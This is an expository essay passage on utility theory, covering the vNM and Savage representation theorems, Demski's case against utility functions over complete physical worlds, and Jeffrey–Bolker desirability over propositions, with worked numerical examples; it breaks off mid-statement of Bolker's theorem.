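# Reductive and Subjective Utility, and Whether Rational Agents Need a Utility Function

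## Preferences, utility functions and expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In this theory, the agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each thing that might happen, and a probability to each way events might turn out. It prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing good means to whatever ends one has.

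Many people take the theory to imply that a rational agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every complete way the world could be. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) calls this view "reductive utility" and argues against it. It draws on an older theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent values propositions such as "it rains tomorrow" and needs no opinion about complete worlds. Other critics go further and doubt that rational preferences have to be representable by numbers at all. Both disputes depend on exactly what the standard theorems prove, and those theorems start from preferences rather than numbers.

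### Preference

Write A ≾ B for "the agent finds B at least as desirable as A". If A ≾ B holds and B ≾ A does not, the agent strictly prefers B, written A ≺ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. Decision theorists usually ask two things of this relation:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≾ B or B ≾ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≾ B and B ≾ C, then A ≾ C.

Completeness is a demanding requirement, because the agent must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. It is hard to see why rationality should require anyone to rank these, and such gaps in preferences are one of the main arguments against numerical utility. Most decision theorists accept Jeffrey's weaker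 requirement that an agent with gaps could fill them without breaking any other rule.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a woman finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a dollar to swap C for A. She is back where she started, less a dollar, and her preferences allow her to repeat the cycle. The argument assumes that she will make any trade she finds at least as good as keeping what she has. The American statistician Leonard Savage defended transitivity by introspection instead. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, he reported that noticing a cycle in his preferences felt much like noticing a contradiction, and that at least one of the three preferences always disappeared when he examined them.

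Larry Temkin and others disagree, arguing that what matters in a comparison can depend on the pair being compared. Speed may matter most between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C, in which case the three judgements need not be transitive. John Broome replies that how desirable a fully described option is cannot depend on what it is compared with. If the alternatives do change how the agent sees a car, the description of that car should include this.

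### Numbers that stand for an ordering

A function u represents a preference relation ≾ if, for all options A and B, u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≾ B. When there are finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. The proof mostly consists of ordering the options from worst to best and numbering them.

These numbers are ordinal utilities, which means that only their order matters. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk can have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 0 and −8. Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless. Suppose four prospects have ordinal utilities of 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even chance of the prospects at 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of those at 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 preserves the order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the two gambles.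 An agent who ranks risky options by average utility needs numbers that also measure how far apart the options are.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The way to get such numbers is to look at preferences between gambles. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey saw this in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Their objects are lotteries: prizes with stated probabilities, where a prize may itself be another lottery. They assumed that only the final chance of each prize matters, not the number of draws it takes to get there, and they put four axioms on the agent's preferences:

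- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if A ≾ B ≾ C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A ≾ B, then putting B in place of A as one prize in a lottery, at the same odds, never makes the lottery worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery L by its expected utility, EU(L) = Σ pₖ·u(Oₖ), where pₖ is the chance of outcome Oₖ. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that any other function whose expected value ranks the lotteries the same way has the form a·u + b, with a > 0.

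An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to measure utility from preferences. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. The endpoints of the scale are arbitrary, so we can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility must be 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4.

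Suppose she now has to choose between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and the second gives a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Their expected utilities are 0.375 and 0.4, so she should choose the second. The axioms lead to the same answer without using utility. By independence, she can replace Bangkok in the first gamble with the Cardiff lottery that she finds equally good. That gamble then gives her half of a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, or 37.5 per cent, which is less than the 40 per cent in the second. Utility is a shortcut for substitutions like this one, and the theorem holds because the axioms let the agent make them everywhere.

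If she had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4 and the two gambles at 2.5 and 2.6, in the same order as before. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Temperatures of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, so the first is twice the second only on the Celsius scale. Similarly, there is no fact about how much utility Bangkok has in absolute terms, or whether it has more for one traveller than for another. Two people with identical preferences over these lotteries may feel very differently about the cities. One may love Cardiff, while the other dislikes all three cities and dislikes Cardiff least.

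Critics have attacked both continuity and independence. Continuity implies that a person would accept a small enough chance of death in exchange for ten dollars. Many people deny that they would, though they would presumably accept the small risk of being killed while crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

Independence is harder to defend against a case that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of a hundred tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. The same people would rather have $2,500 on 33 tickets than $2,400 on 34. They can't be maximizing expected utility, whatever their utility function u, because the first choice requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

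One reply is that the outcomes are mislabeled. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than simply getting nothing, and an agent may care about the difference. Wolfgang Schwarz gives this reply in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where he holds that expected utility theory can accommodate agents who care about risk or regret. The reply seems reasonable, but it requires outcomes to include facts about what else might have happened.

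### Three quantities called utility

Much of the confusion about utility functions comes from the word "utility". For Jeremy Bentham and the early utilitarians, it meant felt pleasure and pain, which a person experiences whether or not she has a choice to make. The economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring amounts of it. He concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, that social scientists should compare only more and less. Utility in this weaker sense is an index of preference, like the 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and milk.

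Von Neumann and Morgenstern reintroduced numerical utility, but in a different sense from Bentham's. They defined it as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", a line the online essay *Pinpointing Utility* quotes. Its average guides choice under risk, and the agent's attitudes to gambles determine its size.

This quantity can differ from pleasure even in a rational person. Suppose someone enjoys every year of her life equally, and is offered a gamble, also from *Pinpointing Utility*, that doubles her remaining lifespan with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise kills her. The gamble gives her 1.2 expected lifespans instead of 1, but she can turn it down without breaking any axiom. If death has a utility of 0 and her present lifespan has a utility of 1, her refusal shows only that the doubled lifespan has a utility below 1/0.6, or about 1.67, even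 if it would contain twice the pleasure.

The agent doesn't have to calculate anything either. Schwarz stresses in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the rule of maximizing expected utility specifies which acts are rational, not the mental process that leads to them. A person acting from habit may still follow the rule.

### Savage's theory: probability and utility together

The probabilities in a lottery are given, but in most decisions they aren't. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit, for example, has to judge for herself how likely bad weather is. Savage built his theory for such cases. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten.

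| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | five-egg omelette |

The expected utility of an act f is U(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s)), where the sum runs over the states s. As an invented example, suppose the six-egg omelette is worth 1 and the ruined one 0, while using the saucer is worth 0.95 if the egg is good and 0.75 if it is bad. A cook who is 90 per cent sure the egg is good gets an expected utility of 0.9 from the bowl and 0.93 from the saucer, so she should use the saucer. At 99 per cent the bowl is better, with 0.99 against 0.948. The two acts tie at 93.75 per cent, so anyone who knew the cook's utilities and found her indifferent between the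 acts could work out how confident she was that the egg was good.

This looks circular, because the cook's probabilities come from her utilities, but the traveller's utilities came from known probabilities. Ramsey had found a way to avoid the problem. His method starts with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as that the number of stars is even, and two prizes, one better than the other. Suppose one gamble gives her the better prize if the number is even and the worse one if it is odd, and a second gamble swaps the prizes. If she is indifferent between the two and ranks gambles by expected utility, she must give the proposition a probability of one half. We can then use the proposition as a fair coin to measure her utilities, and use those utilities to work out her other probabilities.

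Savage first derived beliefs from preferences. If someone would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she thinks heads more likely. To do this in general, he needed several postulates. Preferences among acts must be complete and transitive. They must also obey what he called the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the election, and would also buy it if the Democrats won, should buy it without waiting for the result. How much the agent likes a consequence must not depend on the state in which it occurs, and the size of a prize must not affect which event she would rather stake it on. Savage also needed technical conditions, one of which lets the agent divide the states into events as improbable as the proof requires.

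Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u unique up to positive affine transformation, such that she ranks acts by expected utility. Her preferences therefore determine both her beliefs and her values. However, she must have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including an "act" that brings a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Jeffrey's theory does not require preferences over such acts.

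### What utility is a function of

In probability theory, a sample space is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is actual. Savage's states form one, and so would the set of all complete worlds. An event is a set of these possibilities, such as all those in which it rains. A random variable is a function that assigns a number to each possibility. Despite the name, the function itself is definite, and the only uncertainty is about which possibility is actual. A utility function on worlds is a random variable. Its expectation is its probability-weighted average over the whole sample space. Its conditional expectation given an event is the same kind of average over only the possibilities in that event, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one.

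Suppose a walker assigns a dry day a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 10, drizzle a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 4, and a storm a probability of 0.2 and a utility of −1. Her expected utility given rain (drizzle or a storm) is (0.3 · 4 + 0.2 · (−1)) / 0.5 = 2. Her expected utility for the day is 6, whether she takes the probability-weighted average of all three kinds of weather or treats rain as a single outcome with probability 0.5 and utility 2.

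But drizzle is an incomplete outcome. She would value drizzle with an umbrella differently from drizzle without one, so her 4 is already an average. Savage encountered the same problem. He pointed out that a bathing suit cannot count as a consequence, because its value depends on whether the picnic is near water. The consequence has to be something like a refreshing swim with friends. The defence against Allais also leads towards outcomes that include more and more.

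Savage was tempted to treat the complete world, meaning the entire history of the universe, as the object of every decision. He decided against it because he found the idea vague and doubted that anyone could make it precise. He instead recommended "modest little worlds" fitted to the problem at hand.

If complete worlds have utilities, then the walker's 4 for drizzle and 2 for rain are summaries of those utilities. But she might instead value rain and drizzle directly, with no most basic level of outcomes beneath them, and be rational so long as her utilities are consistent with one another and with her probabilities. The expected utility formula calculates the value of gambles from the value of outcomes, while Ramsey and von Neumann inferred the value of outcomes from attitudes to gambles. The theorems do not settle whether the value of complete outcomes or the value of uncertain prospects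 is more basic.

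## Reductive utility as a computable function of complete worlds

If the value of complete outcomes is basic, we need to know what a complete outcome is and what it takes to have a utility for one. Reductive utility, the view Demski opposes in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, gives one answer. It has three tenets:

- A rational agent's beliefs range, roughly speaking, over the physical configurations that the universe could have. These configurations are the worlds, and together they make up the sample space.
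- A utility function, which assigns a real number to each world, represents the agent's preferences.
- This function is computable.

### Physical worlds

The first tenet starts from a picture of physics in which the universe is made of some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings. Everything there is to know about the universe is then a collection of statements about that stuff, such as where each particle is and how it is moving. Demski adds that these basic statements must be logically independent, so that the truth of some never forces the truth or falsity of another, and that together they must determine everything else.

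Suppose a universe consists of three cells, each full or empty. The basic statements are "cell 1 is full", "cell 2 is full" and "cell 3 is full". They are logically independent, so there are 2³ = 8 worlds, which we can write as 000, 001 and so on up to 111, with 1 for full. "At least two cells are full" isn't basic, because the basic statements determine whether it is true. It corresponds to the set of worlds 011, 101, 110 and 111. If there are infinitely many basic statements, each world is an infinite string of zeros and ones. Even though the basic statements are logically independent, an agent may still treat one as evidence for another, and think that cell 2 is probably full if cell 1 is.

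Physical reductionism motivates this tenet. If physics is the whole truth about the universe, then all uncertainty is about which physical configuration is actual, so it seems natural to use those configurations as the sample space. Demski calls this picture the "view from nowhere," Thomas Nagel's phrase, because the list of worlds does not depend on who the agent is or what she can think about. An agent might know the whole physical history of the universe and still wonder where in it she is. Demski still counts a view as reductive if it adds facts about the agent's own location.

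### A number for every world

According to the second tenet, only worlds have utilities of their own. The utility of rain is just the average utility of the worlds in which it rains.

*Utility*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, gives a reason for using a single function. Schwarz lists bodily cravings, moral commitments and self-image among the things that move people, and points out that nobody can choose one act on moral grounds and a different act on emotional grounds. An agent has one choice to make, so she has to weigh all her motives against each other somehow.

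Schwarz's case for applying the function to worlds starts from the observation that people desire states of affairs rather than things. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and merely owning a cup of tea locked in a safe would not satisfy her. But most states of affairs leave open details that matter. The utility of drizzle, for example, is an average over cases where one has an umbrella and cases where one doesn't. A complete world settles every such detail, so its utility can't be an average of this kind.

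One consequence of this tenet is that utility can depend on things the agent never observes. Suppose a woman plants an orchard for her great-grandchildren. After her death, the trees bear fruit in one world and are destroyed by fire in another. Her experiences are the same in both, but she can give the first a higher utility. Demski remarks that this is incompatible with standard reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems to earn rewards, where preferences depend only on what the system observes. It doesn't distinguish reductive utility from Jeffrey's theory, however, because in that theory an agent can also value the proposition that the trees will bear fruit.

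The reductive view also leaves no uncertainty about value once the world is fixed. Suppose someone knows every physical fact about fish and still wonders how much their suffering matters. On the reductive view, she has only one world left to consider, with only one utility. If there are moral facts for her to be unsure of, they must follow from facts about the universe. This makes the view awkward to apply to agents who are unsure of their own values.

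The function must also identify whatever the agent values from a low-level description of the world. In a universe that is a ten-by-ten grid of cells, for example, an agent might value squares, meaning full two-by-two blocks. She needs only the concept of a square, but her utility function starts from a string of a hundred zeros and ones, so it must include a procedure for finding squares, such as checking each of the 81 places where one could be. If she values beauty and consciousness in our universe, the function must include what Demski calls a beauty-detector and a consciousness-detector, both of which must work from facts about quarks.

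Nobody knows how to write such detectors, which makes it hard to believe that people use the function when they decide what to do. The function could still exist, because if consciousness depends entirely on physical facts, then some function maps physical configurations to facts about consciousness, even if nobody can state it.

### Computability

To define a computable utility function, Demski represents a world as an infinite string of zeros and ones that records which basic statements are true. The function u is computable if some program takes any world w and any margin of error ε > 0, prints a number within ε of u(w), and stops. Since the program has to stop, it can read only finitely many digits of the string.

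This requirement is easy to satisfy in some cases. Suppose each day is either good or bad, and a good first day adds 1/2 to the utility of the world, a good second day 1/4, a good third day 1/8, and so on. To find the utility to within 0.01, a program needs to read only the first seven days, because all later days together add at most 1/128, or about 0.008. However, the requirement excludes some simple preferences about an infinite future, such as wanting someone to press a certain button, no matter when.

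The main reason for the third tenet is that an agent has to be able to use its utility function. An agent that chooses by searching through possibilities and scoring each one needs to compute the scores. If the function is a module in the brain, the brain has to be able to run it. It also seems odd for an agent whose thinking is all computation to have preferences that no computation could capture. Demski presents these arguments without endorsing them. They assume that the agent works with the utilities of whole worlds, not just with estimates of how well things are likely to go.

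### Holding one tenet without the others

A person can accept some of these tenets and reject the rest. For example, a physicalist believes that every world is a physical configuration, but she may be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to live to sixty. Her ranking of worlds is then incomplete, so no utility function represents her preferences.

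Someone else might believe in immaterial souls and want hers to reach salvation, however long it takes. She could have a utility function on worlds, but her worlds would not be purely physical, and the function would not be computable because no finite stretch of time would show that salvation never comes. A physicalist who wants life to survive forever has the same problem with computability, so he holds the first two tenets but not the third.

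Savage's cook has a utility function that is computable but not defined in terms of physics. There are only a few possible consequences for her omelette, so she could list their utilities. A commenter on Demski's post defended a more ambitious version, in which utility should be a function of the universe described in "macroscopic" terms, such as people. Microscopic physics would be relevant only when the agent learns in finer detail how the macroscopic things behave.

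The third tenet depends on the second, because without a function on worlds there is nothing to compute. But the underlying requirement, that agents be able to compute their own valuations, can also apply to agents that value propositions.

In December 2021, Ben Pace reviewed the post and mentioned that he couldn't recall why it mattered that utility was computable. Demski replied that he had made the reductive view a bit more extreme than necessary because he secretly wanted to make three points. The first two were that we can define beliefs directly on events, without worlds, and that we can do the same for utility. The third was that an uncomputable utility function seems strange if utility is basically a function on worlds, but less strange if the agent only deals with expectations about events. He said he had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration" instead of making these points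 separately. He also said that most of the ideas were Jeffrey's, from decades earlier.

This affects what his arguments can show. An uncomputable utility function is still a utility function on worlds, and an agent who never thinks about quarks may still have utilities for worlds she describes in other terms. Demski's alternative doesn't require worlds of any kind, so the second tenet matters most to the dispute. In another exchange, he conceded that the post hadn't made much of a case against utility functions as such and had only offered a plausible alternative to one view that includes them.

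### Older forms of the idea

The second tenet is much older than Demski's post. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey assigned values to total courses of events, meaning everything that happens, rather than to particular events within them. He also used worlds to define what it means for an agent not to care about a proposition. For example, an agent doesn't care whether the number of stars is even if any two worlds that differ only in that respect have equal value to the agent.

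A complete world already settles whether the number of stars is even, so a gamble on that proposition can't offer the same world as the prize both if the number is even and if it is odd. Ramsey therefore also had to allow prizes that are nearly complete worlds. He did not define values for ordinary propositions, although he could have done so by averaging the values of worlds. In 1981 David Lewis gave each proposition the average value of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. *Letters from Long Ago*, which discusses Lewis's theory, also starts with the agent's beliefs as a probability distribution over a set of worlds, finite for simplicity, and treats a proposition as a subset of them.

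This is now standard. The philosopher Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes "the most common approach in decision theory" as one that represents an agent's values by a function from possible worlds to real numbers. Her probabilities cover the worlds that are possible as far as she knows. Most theories, he writes, then let us treat the value of an act A as

Σ P_A(w)·u(w),

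where P_A(w) is the probability of world w on the supposition that she does A. Evidential decision theorists take this to be the probability of w given the evidence that her doing A would provide. Causal decision theorists want it to reflect what A would bring about. They disagree about P_A but can share u.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma*, likewise says that both camps begin with states that fix the agent's welfare. She notes that Savage's formula takes the expectation of that welfare, in the general statistical sense. This is the textbook treatment of utility as a random variable, and it doesn't require physical worlds or computable functions.

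### Does anyone hold the whole view?

Demski knew he might be attacking a straw man, since he couldn't recall seeing anyone lay out and defend reductive utility except in conversation. But he had some evidence that people believed it, or something close to it. Another AI alignment researcher had said similar things to him around 2019, and Demski thought the assumption that human utility must be computable would have seemed natural around 2014 on LessWrong, the forum where he posted. Pace wrote in his review that he had felt dread on reading the post because he held the view it described.

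Some commenters thought the problem lay in the first tenet. One objected that a point in a sample space is a possible result of a probability experiment, which is a simplified model of some process, and not a configuration of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates expected utility with a decision about whether to take an umbrella, using just two states, "it rains" and "it does not rain".

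*Against Possible Worlds* makes this objection at length. If we had to justify the two outcomes of a coin toss by surveying all possible worlds, we would have to consider irrelevant facts, such as whether someone on the other side of the planet is wearing a blue cap. No human could do this. Possible worlds also can't represent ignorance of mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 121,735,329th digit of pi should presumably assign a probability of one half to its being odd, but the digit is the same in every possible world because only one answer is logically consistent. One reader asked whether anybody actually recommends imagining an entire world to solve a simple probability problem.

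Probably nobody pictures complete worlds. But the second tenet doesn't require anyone to, because expected utility theory is about which acts are rational, not how people think. We can use the normal distribution without picturing every real number, and a function on worlds can likewise represent someone's preferences even if she never pictures a world. The impossibility of surveying worlds is a bigger problem for the third tenet, because the main reason for adopting it was that agents have to compute with their utility functions.

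The objection also leaves open whether the utility of a modelled outcome is basic or an average over more detailed possibilities. The commenter who raised it held that utility applies to events, not to worlds or even single outcomes. This amounts to giving up the second tenet and is close to Demski's own position.

Demski agreed that worlds are better thought of as something the agent imagines than as arrangements of quarks, but he saw no reason to think that an agent ever finishes imagining one. The agent can always add another fact, even one that makes no difference to anything else. People added atoms and quarks to their picture of the world without necessarily changing the rest of it, so the earlier picture had not settled everything. If someone supposes that there is nothing else to add, Demski would treat this as one more proposition in her description, not as a sign that she has reached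 a complete world.

A reader of *Against Possible Worlds* gives a practical example. Suppose we flip a coin a hundred times to test whether it is biased, and the results split 48 to 52. While we are away, a magician swaps the coin for one with two heads, and the next hundred flips all come up heads. If we modeled this as a series of flips of a single coin, no outcome in our sample space includes a swap. We have to enlarge the sample space to make sense of what happened, and we have no guarantee that the new one will be large enough.

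Savage's small worlds have the same limitation. Demski argued that if we use them, we also need to explain how to extend a small world that turns out to be too small, and how an agent's valuations in different small worlds should fit together. The result would look a lot like Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent values many partial descriptions and need not have a final description.

This seems to me a good reply to anyone who treats the outcomes of a simple model as complete.

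Demski's point is less effective against someone who believes in complete worlds but doesn't claim that anyone can describe them. Every detail of the universe may be settled even if every description leaves something out, and a utility function on complete worlds could still exist. The point counts against that function only if an agent's utilities have to be attitudes to things she can think about.

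## Desirability, or value assigned to propositions

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey treated utilities as attitudes to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", which are also what an agent believes. Savage kept acts, states and consequences apart, but for Jeffrey they are all propositions. "I go to the lake" is an act because the agent can make it true, and she can also have an opinion about how likely she is to do so. Fishburn, in a survey of expected utility theories, calls this a "mono-set" theory because probabilities and utilities apply to a single set of propositions. Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition A its desirability, V(A).

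### Propositions with no bottom level

The propositions form a Boolean algebra, so if A and B are among them, so are "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". They therefore include the tautology T, which is true whatever happens, and the contradiction F, which cannot be true. The agent has preferences about every proposition except F, because desirability will be an average over the ways a proposition could be true, and F has none.

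Bolker, whose theorem provides the foundations of the theory, made two more assumptions about the algebra. The first is that it is complete, meaning that it contains the disjunction of any set of its propositions, even an infinite set. If the algebra contains "she visits on day 1", "she visits on day 2" and so on without end, it must also contain "she visits some day". This kind of completeness is unrelated to the completeness of preferences.

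The algebra is also atomless, which means that any proposition in it other than F follows from a more specific proposition that is also not F. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) illustrates this with the swim. The swimmer might or might not get cramp, and if she gets cramp she might or might not drown. In an atomless algebra, such splitting never ends. The universe of three cells, each full or empty, isn't atomless, because its eight worlds are propositions that can't be split further within the algebra.

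A pointer spun on a dial marked from 0 to 1 gives an example of an algebra that is complete and atomless. Each proposition is that the pointer stops in a particular part of the dial, and two parts count as the same proposition if the difference between them has probability zero. We can always cut a part with positive length in half, so there are no atoms. "The pointer stops at exactly 0.3" has probability zero and so counts as the contradiction. The agent can consider narrower and narrower intervals around 0.3, but no proposition in the algebra gives the pointer's exact position.

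The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Measure algebra (measure theory)* gives a theorem of Carathéodory's that every separable, atomless algebra with a probability measure has the same structure as the dial. Roughly, an algebra is separable if countably many of its propositions are enough to approximate all the others.

### The desirability rule

If A and B are incompatible, their desirabilities must satisfy

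V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Dividing by P(A) + P(B) gives each proposition the probability it has if one of the two is true. The desirability of "A or B" is therefore how good the agent expects things to be if "A or B" is true.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a dry picnic, which has a desirability of 10 for her, and a 10 per cent chance of a wet picnic, which has a desirability of −6. Then "picnic" has a desirability of (0.3 · 10 + 0.1 · (−6)) / 0.4 = 6.

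Now she remembers that there might be wasps. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a dry picnic with wasps, which she values at 4. That leaves 20 per cent for a dry picnic without wasps. If "dry picnic" is still worth 10, a dry picnic without wasps must be worth 13, because (0.1 · 4 + 0.2 · 13) / 0.3 = 10.

Suppose she finds that she values it at only 12. Her values are now incoherent, because the average of the two cases is about 9.33 rather than 10. She could lower "dry picnic" to 9.33, but then she would also have to lower "picnic" to 5.5. She could instead decide that wasps bother her less than she thought and raise the picnic with wasps from 4 to 6. Or she could keep all her values and lower the probability of a dry picnic with wasps to 7.5 per cent. The rule permits all three repairs and doesn't favour any of them.

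She can also divide the picnic by whether her sister comes instead of by the weather. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a picnic with her sister, worth 9, then a picnic without her sister must be worth 3, because "picnic" is worth 6 however she divides it. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and considers it indispensable. He argues that without it, an agent can be sure of getting the right answer only by using outcomes that settle everything she cares about, and people hardly ever face decisions in that form.

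### Desirability as the value of news

Jeffrey interpreted the desirability of a proposition as how welcome it would be as news. Joyce similarly defines an agent as preferring X to Y if, all things considered, she would rather learn that X is true than that Y is. By convention, the tautology T has a desirability V(T) of 0 because it is no news at all, so good news has a positive desirability and bad news a negative one. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) makes V(T) = 0 an axiom, but notes that Jeffrey used it only to fix the zero of the scale.

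The convention that the tautology has desirability 0 lets us calculate the desirability of a proposition's negation. "Picnic or no picnic" is a tautology, so 0.4 · 6 + 0.6 · V(no picnic) = 0, and "no picnic" has a desirability of −4. A wet picnic, at −6, would be worse news than no picnic. In general, V(not A) = −P(A)·V(A) / P(not A).

News value depends on what the agent already expects. Suppose she becomes 90 per cent sure that there will be a picnic, while the gap of 10 between "picnic" and "no picnic" stays the same. The desirability of "picnic" becomes 1 and that of "no picnic" becomes −9. She still likes picnics as much as she did, but hearing that there will be one is hardly news. If she becomes certain of the picnic, its desirability is 0, the same as the tautology's, and the rule no longer assigns a desirability to "no picnic".

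*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* criticizes the theory in Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* on this point. It considers someone who has irrevocably decided on one act and wants to compare two others that she is sure she won't perform. She may well think that one of them would have been better than the other, but she can't express this in Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey replied that we should distinguish her desirabilities before she made up her mind from those afterwards. This explains how she can be glad of her decision, but not how she can rank the acts she has ruled out.

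The desirability of news is distinct from the experience of hearing it. A mother who hears that one of her two sons is in hospital, but not which one, may be more distressed than she would be if she knew, whichever son it was. This doesn't violate the desirability rule, because V measures how much she wants it to be true that one of them is in hospital, not how she feels when she hears it.

A more serious problem is that good news isn't always a good reason to act. Broome describes two twins who must each choose to act nicely or nastily, and who care only about their own payoffs. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets 0. The twins think very much alike, so suppose one is 90 per cent sure her sister will choose as she does. Her expected payoff is 0.9 · 5 + 0.1 · 0 = 4.5 if she acts nicely and 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 7 = 1.6 if she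 acts nastily, so learning that she will act nicely would be better news. But she has no influence on her sister, and whatever her sister does, she gets more by acting nastily.

Most people conclude that she should act nastily, which counts against choosing acts by their desirability. Broome replies that this is an objection to Jeffrey's theory only as a theory of decision. As a theory of value it gives the right answer, since it would be better for her if she turned out to act nicely. I think he is right, but it means an agent may need something besides desirabilities to decide what to do.

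### Bolker's axioms

Bolker started from the agent's preferences among propositions and asked when probabilities and desirabilities can represent them. His axioms concern ordering, averaging, impartiality and continuity.

Ordering requires that preferences between pieces of news be complete and transitive. If someone would rather hear that her train is on time than that the rain has stopped, and would rather hear that the rain has stopped than that the café is open, then by transitivity she must prefer the news about the train to the news about the café.

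Averaging applies to incompatible propositions. If A ≺ B, then A ≺ (A or B) ≺ B, and if A ~ B, then "A or B" is as good as each of them. The online essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum. She should rank the prospect of visiting one or the other between the two. Bradley explains such judgements by the principle that a prospect can't be better than the best way it could come about, or worse than the worst.

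This axiom is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which applies to mixtures of two prospects at any odds. Here the two museum visits have only the probabilities the visitor already gives them. Allais's case need not violate Bolker's axioms, because different ways of ending up with nothing are different propositions and can have different desirabilities.

Averaging also requires the agent to give every proposition except F a positive probability. If the agent prefers one of A and B to the other, the axiom requires "A or B" to rank strictly between them. But if B had probability zero, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A. Broome reports Bolker's defence, which is that we can simply leave out of the algebra any proposition to which the agent gives no chance.

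Impartiality is harder to motivate. Suppose someone is waiting for a parcel and doesn't mind whether it comes on Monday or Tuesday, but would hate it to get lost. If she thinks Monday is more likely than Tuesday, then "Monday or lost" is better news than "Tuesday or lost", because the bad possibility makes up a smaller share of it. So if she finds these two equally good, she must think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whatever the third possibility is. If she is indifferent between "Monday or lost" and "Tuesday or lost", and arrival today would delight her, she must also be indifferent between "Monday or today" and "Tuesday or today".

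Suppose that A, B and C are incompatible with one another, and that the agent is indifferent between A and B (written A ~ B) but not between A and C. If (A or C) ~ (B or C), then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D that is incompatible with both A and B.

Broome finds this axiom unsatisfactory in one respect, because we can explain why it is reasonable only by assuming that desirabilities are probability-weighted averages, which is what the axioms are supposed to establish. But he points out that Savage's postulate about the size of prizes has the same problem.

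Continuity applies to infinite sequences of propositions. Suppose each of A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on implies the next, and A is their disjunction. If A lies strictly between two other propositions in the agent's ranking, then from some point on every Aₙ does too. The same holds for increasingly specific sequences, with A as their conjunction, as long as A is not F. For example, suppose a father would rather hear that his daughter will visit some day than that he has won a small prize. Then for some number n, perhaps very large, he would also rather hear that she will visit within n days than that he has won the prize.

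### Bolker's theorem

Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences on a complete, atomless algebra satisfy these axioms, then there is a probability measure P and a signed measure ν such that, for all A and B other than F,

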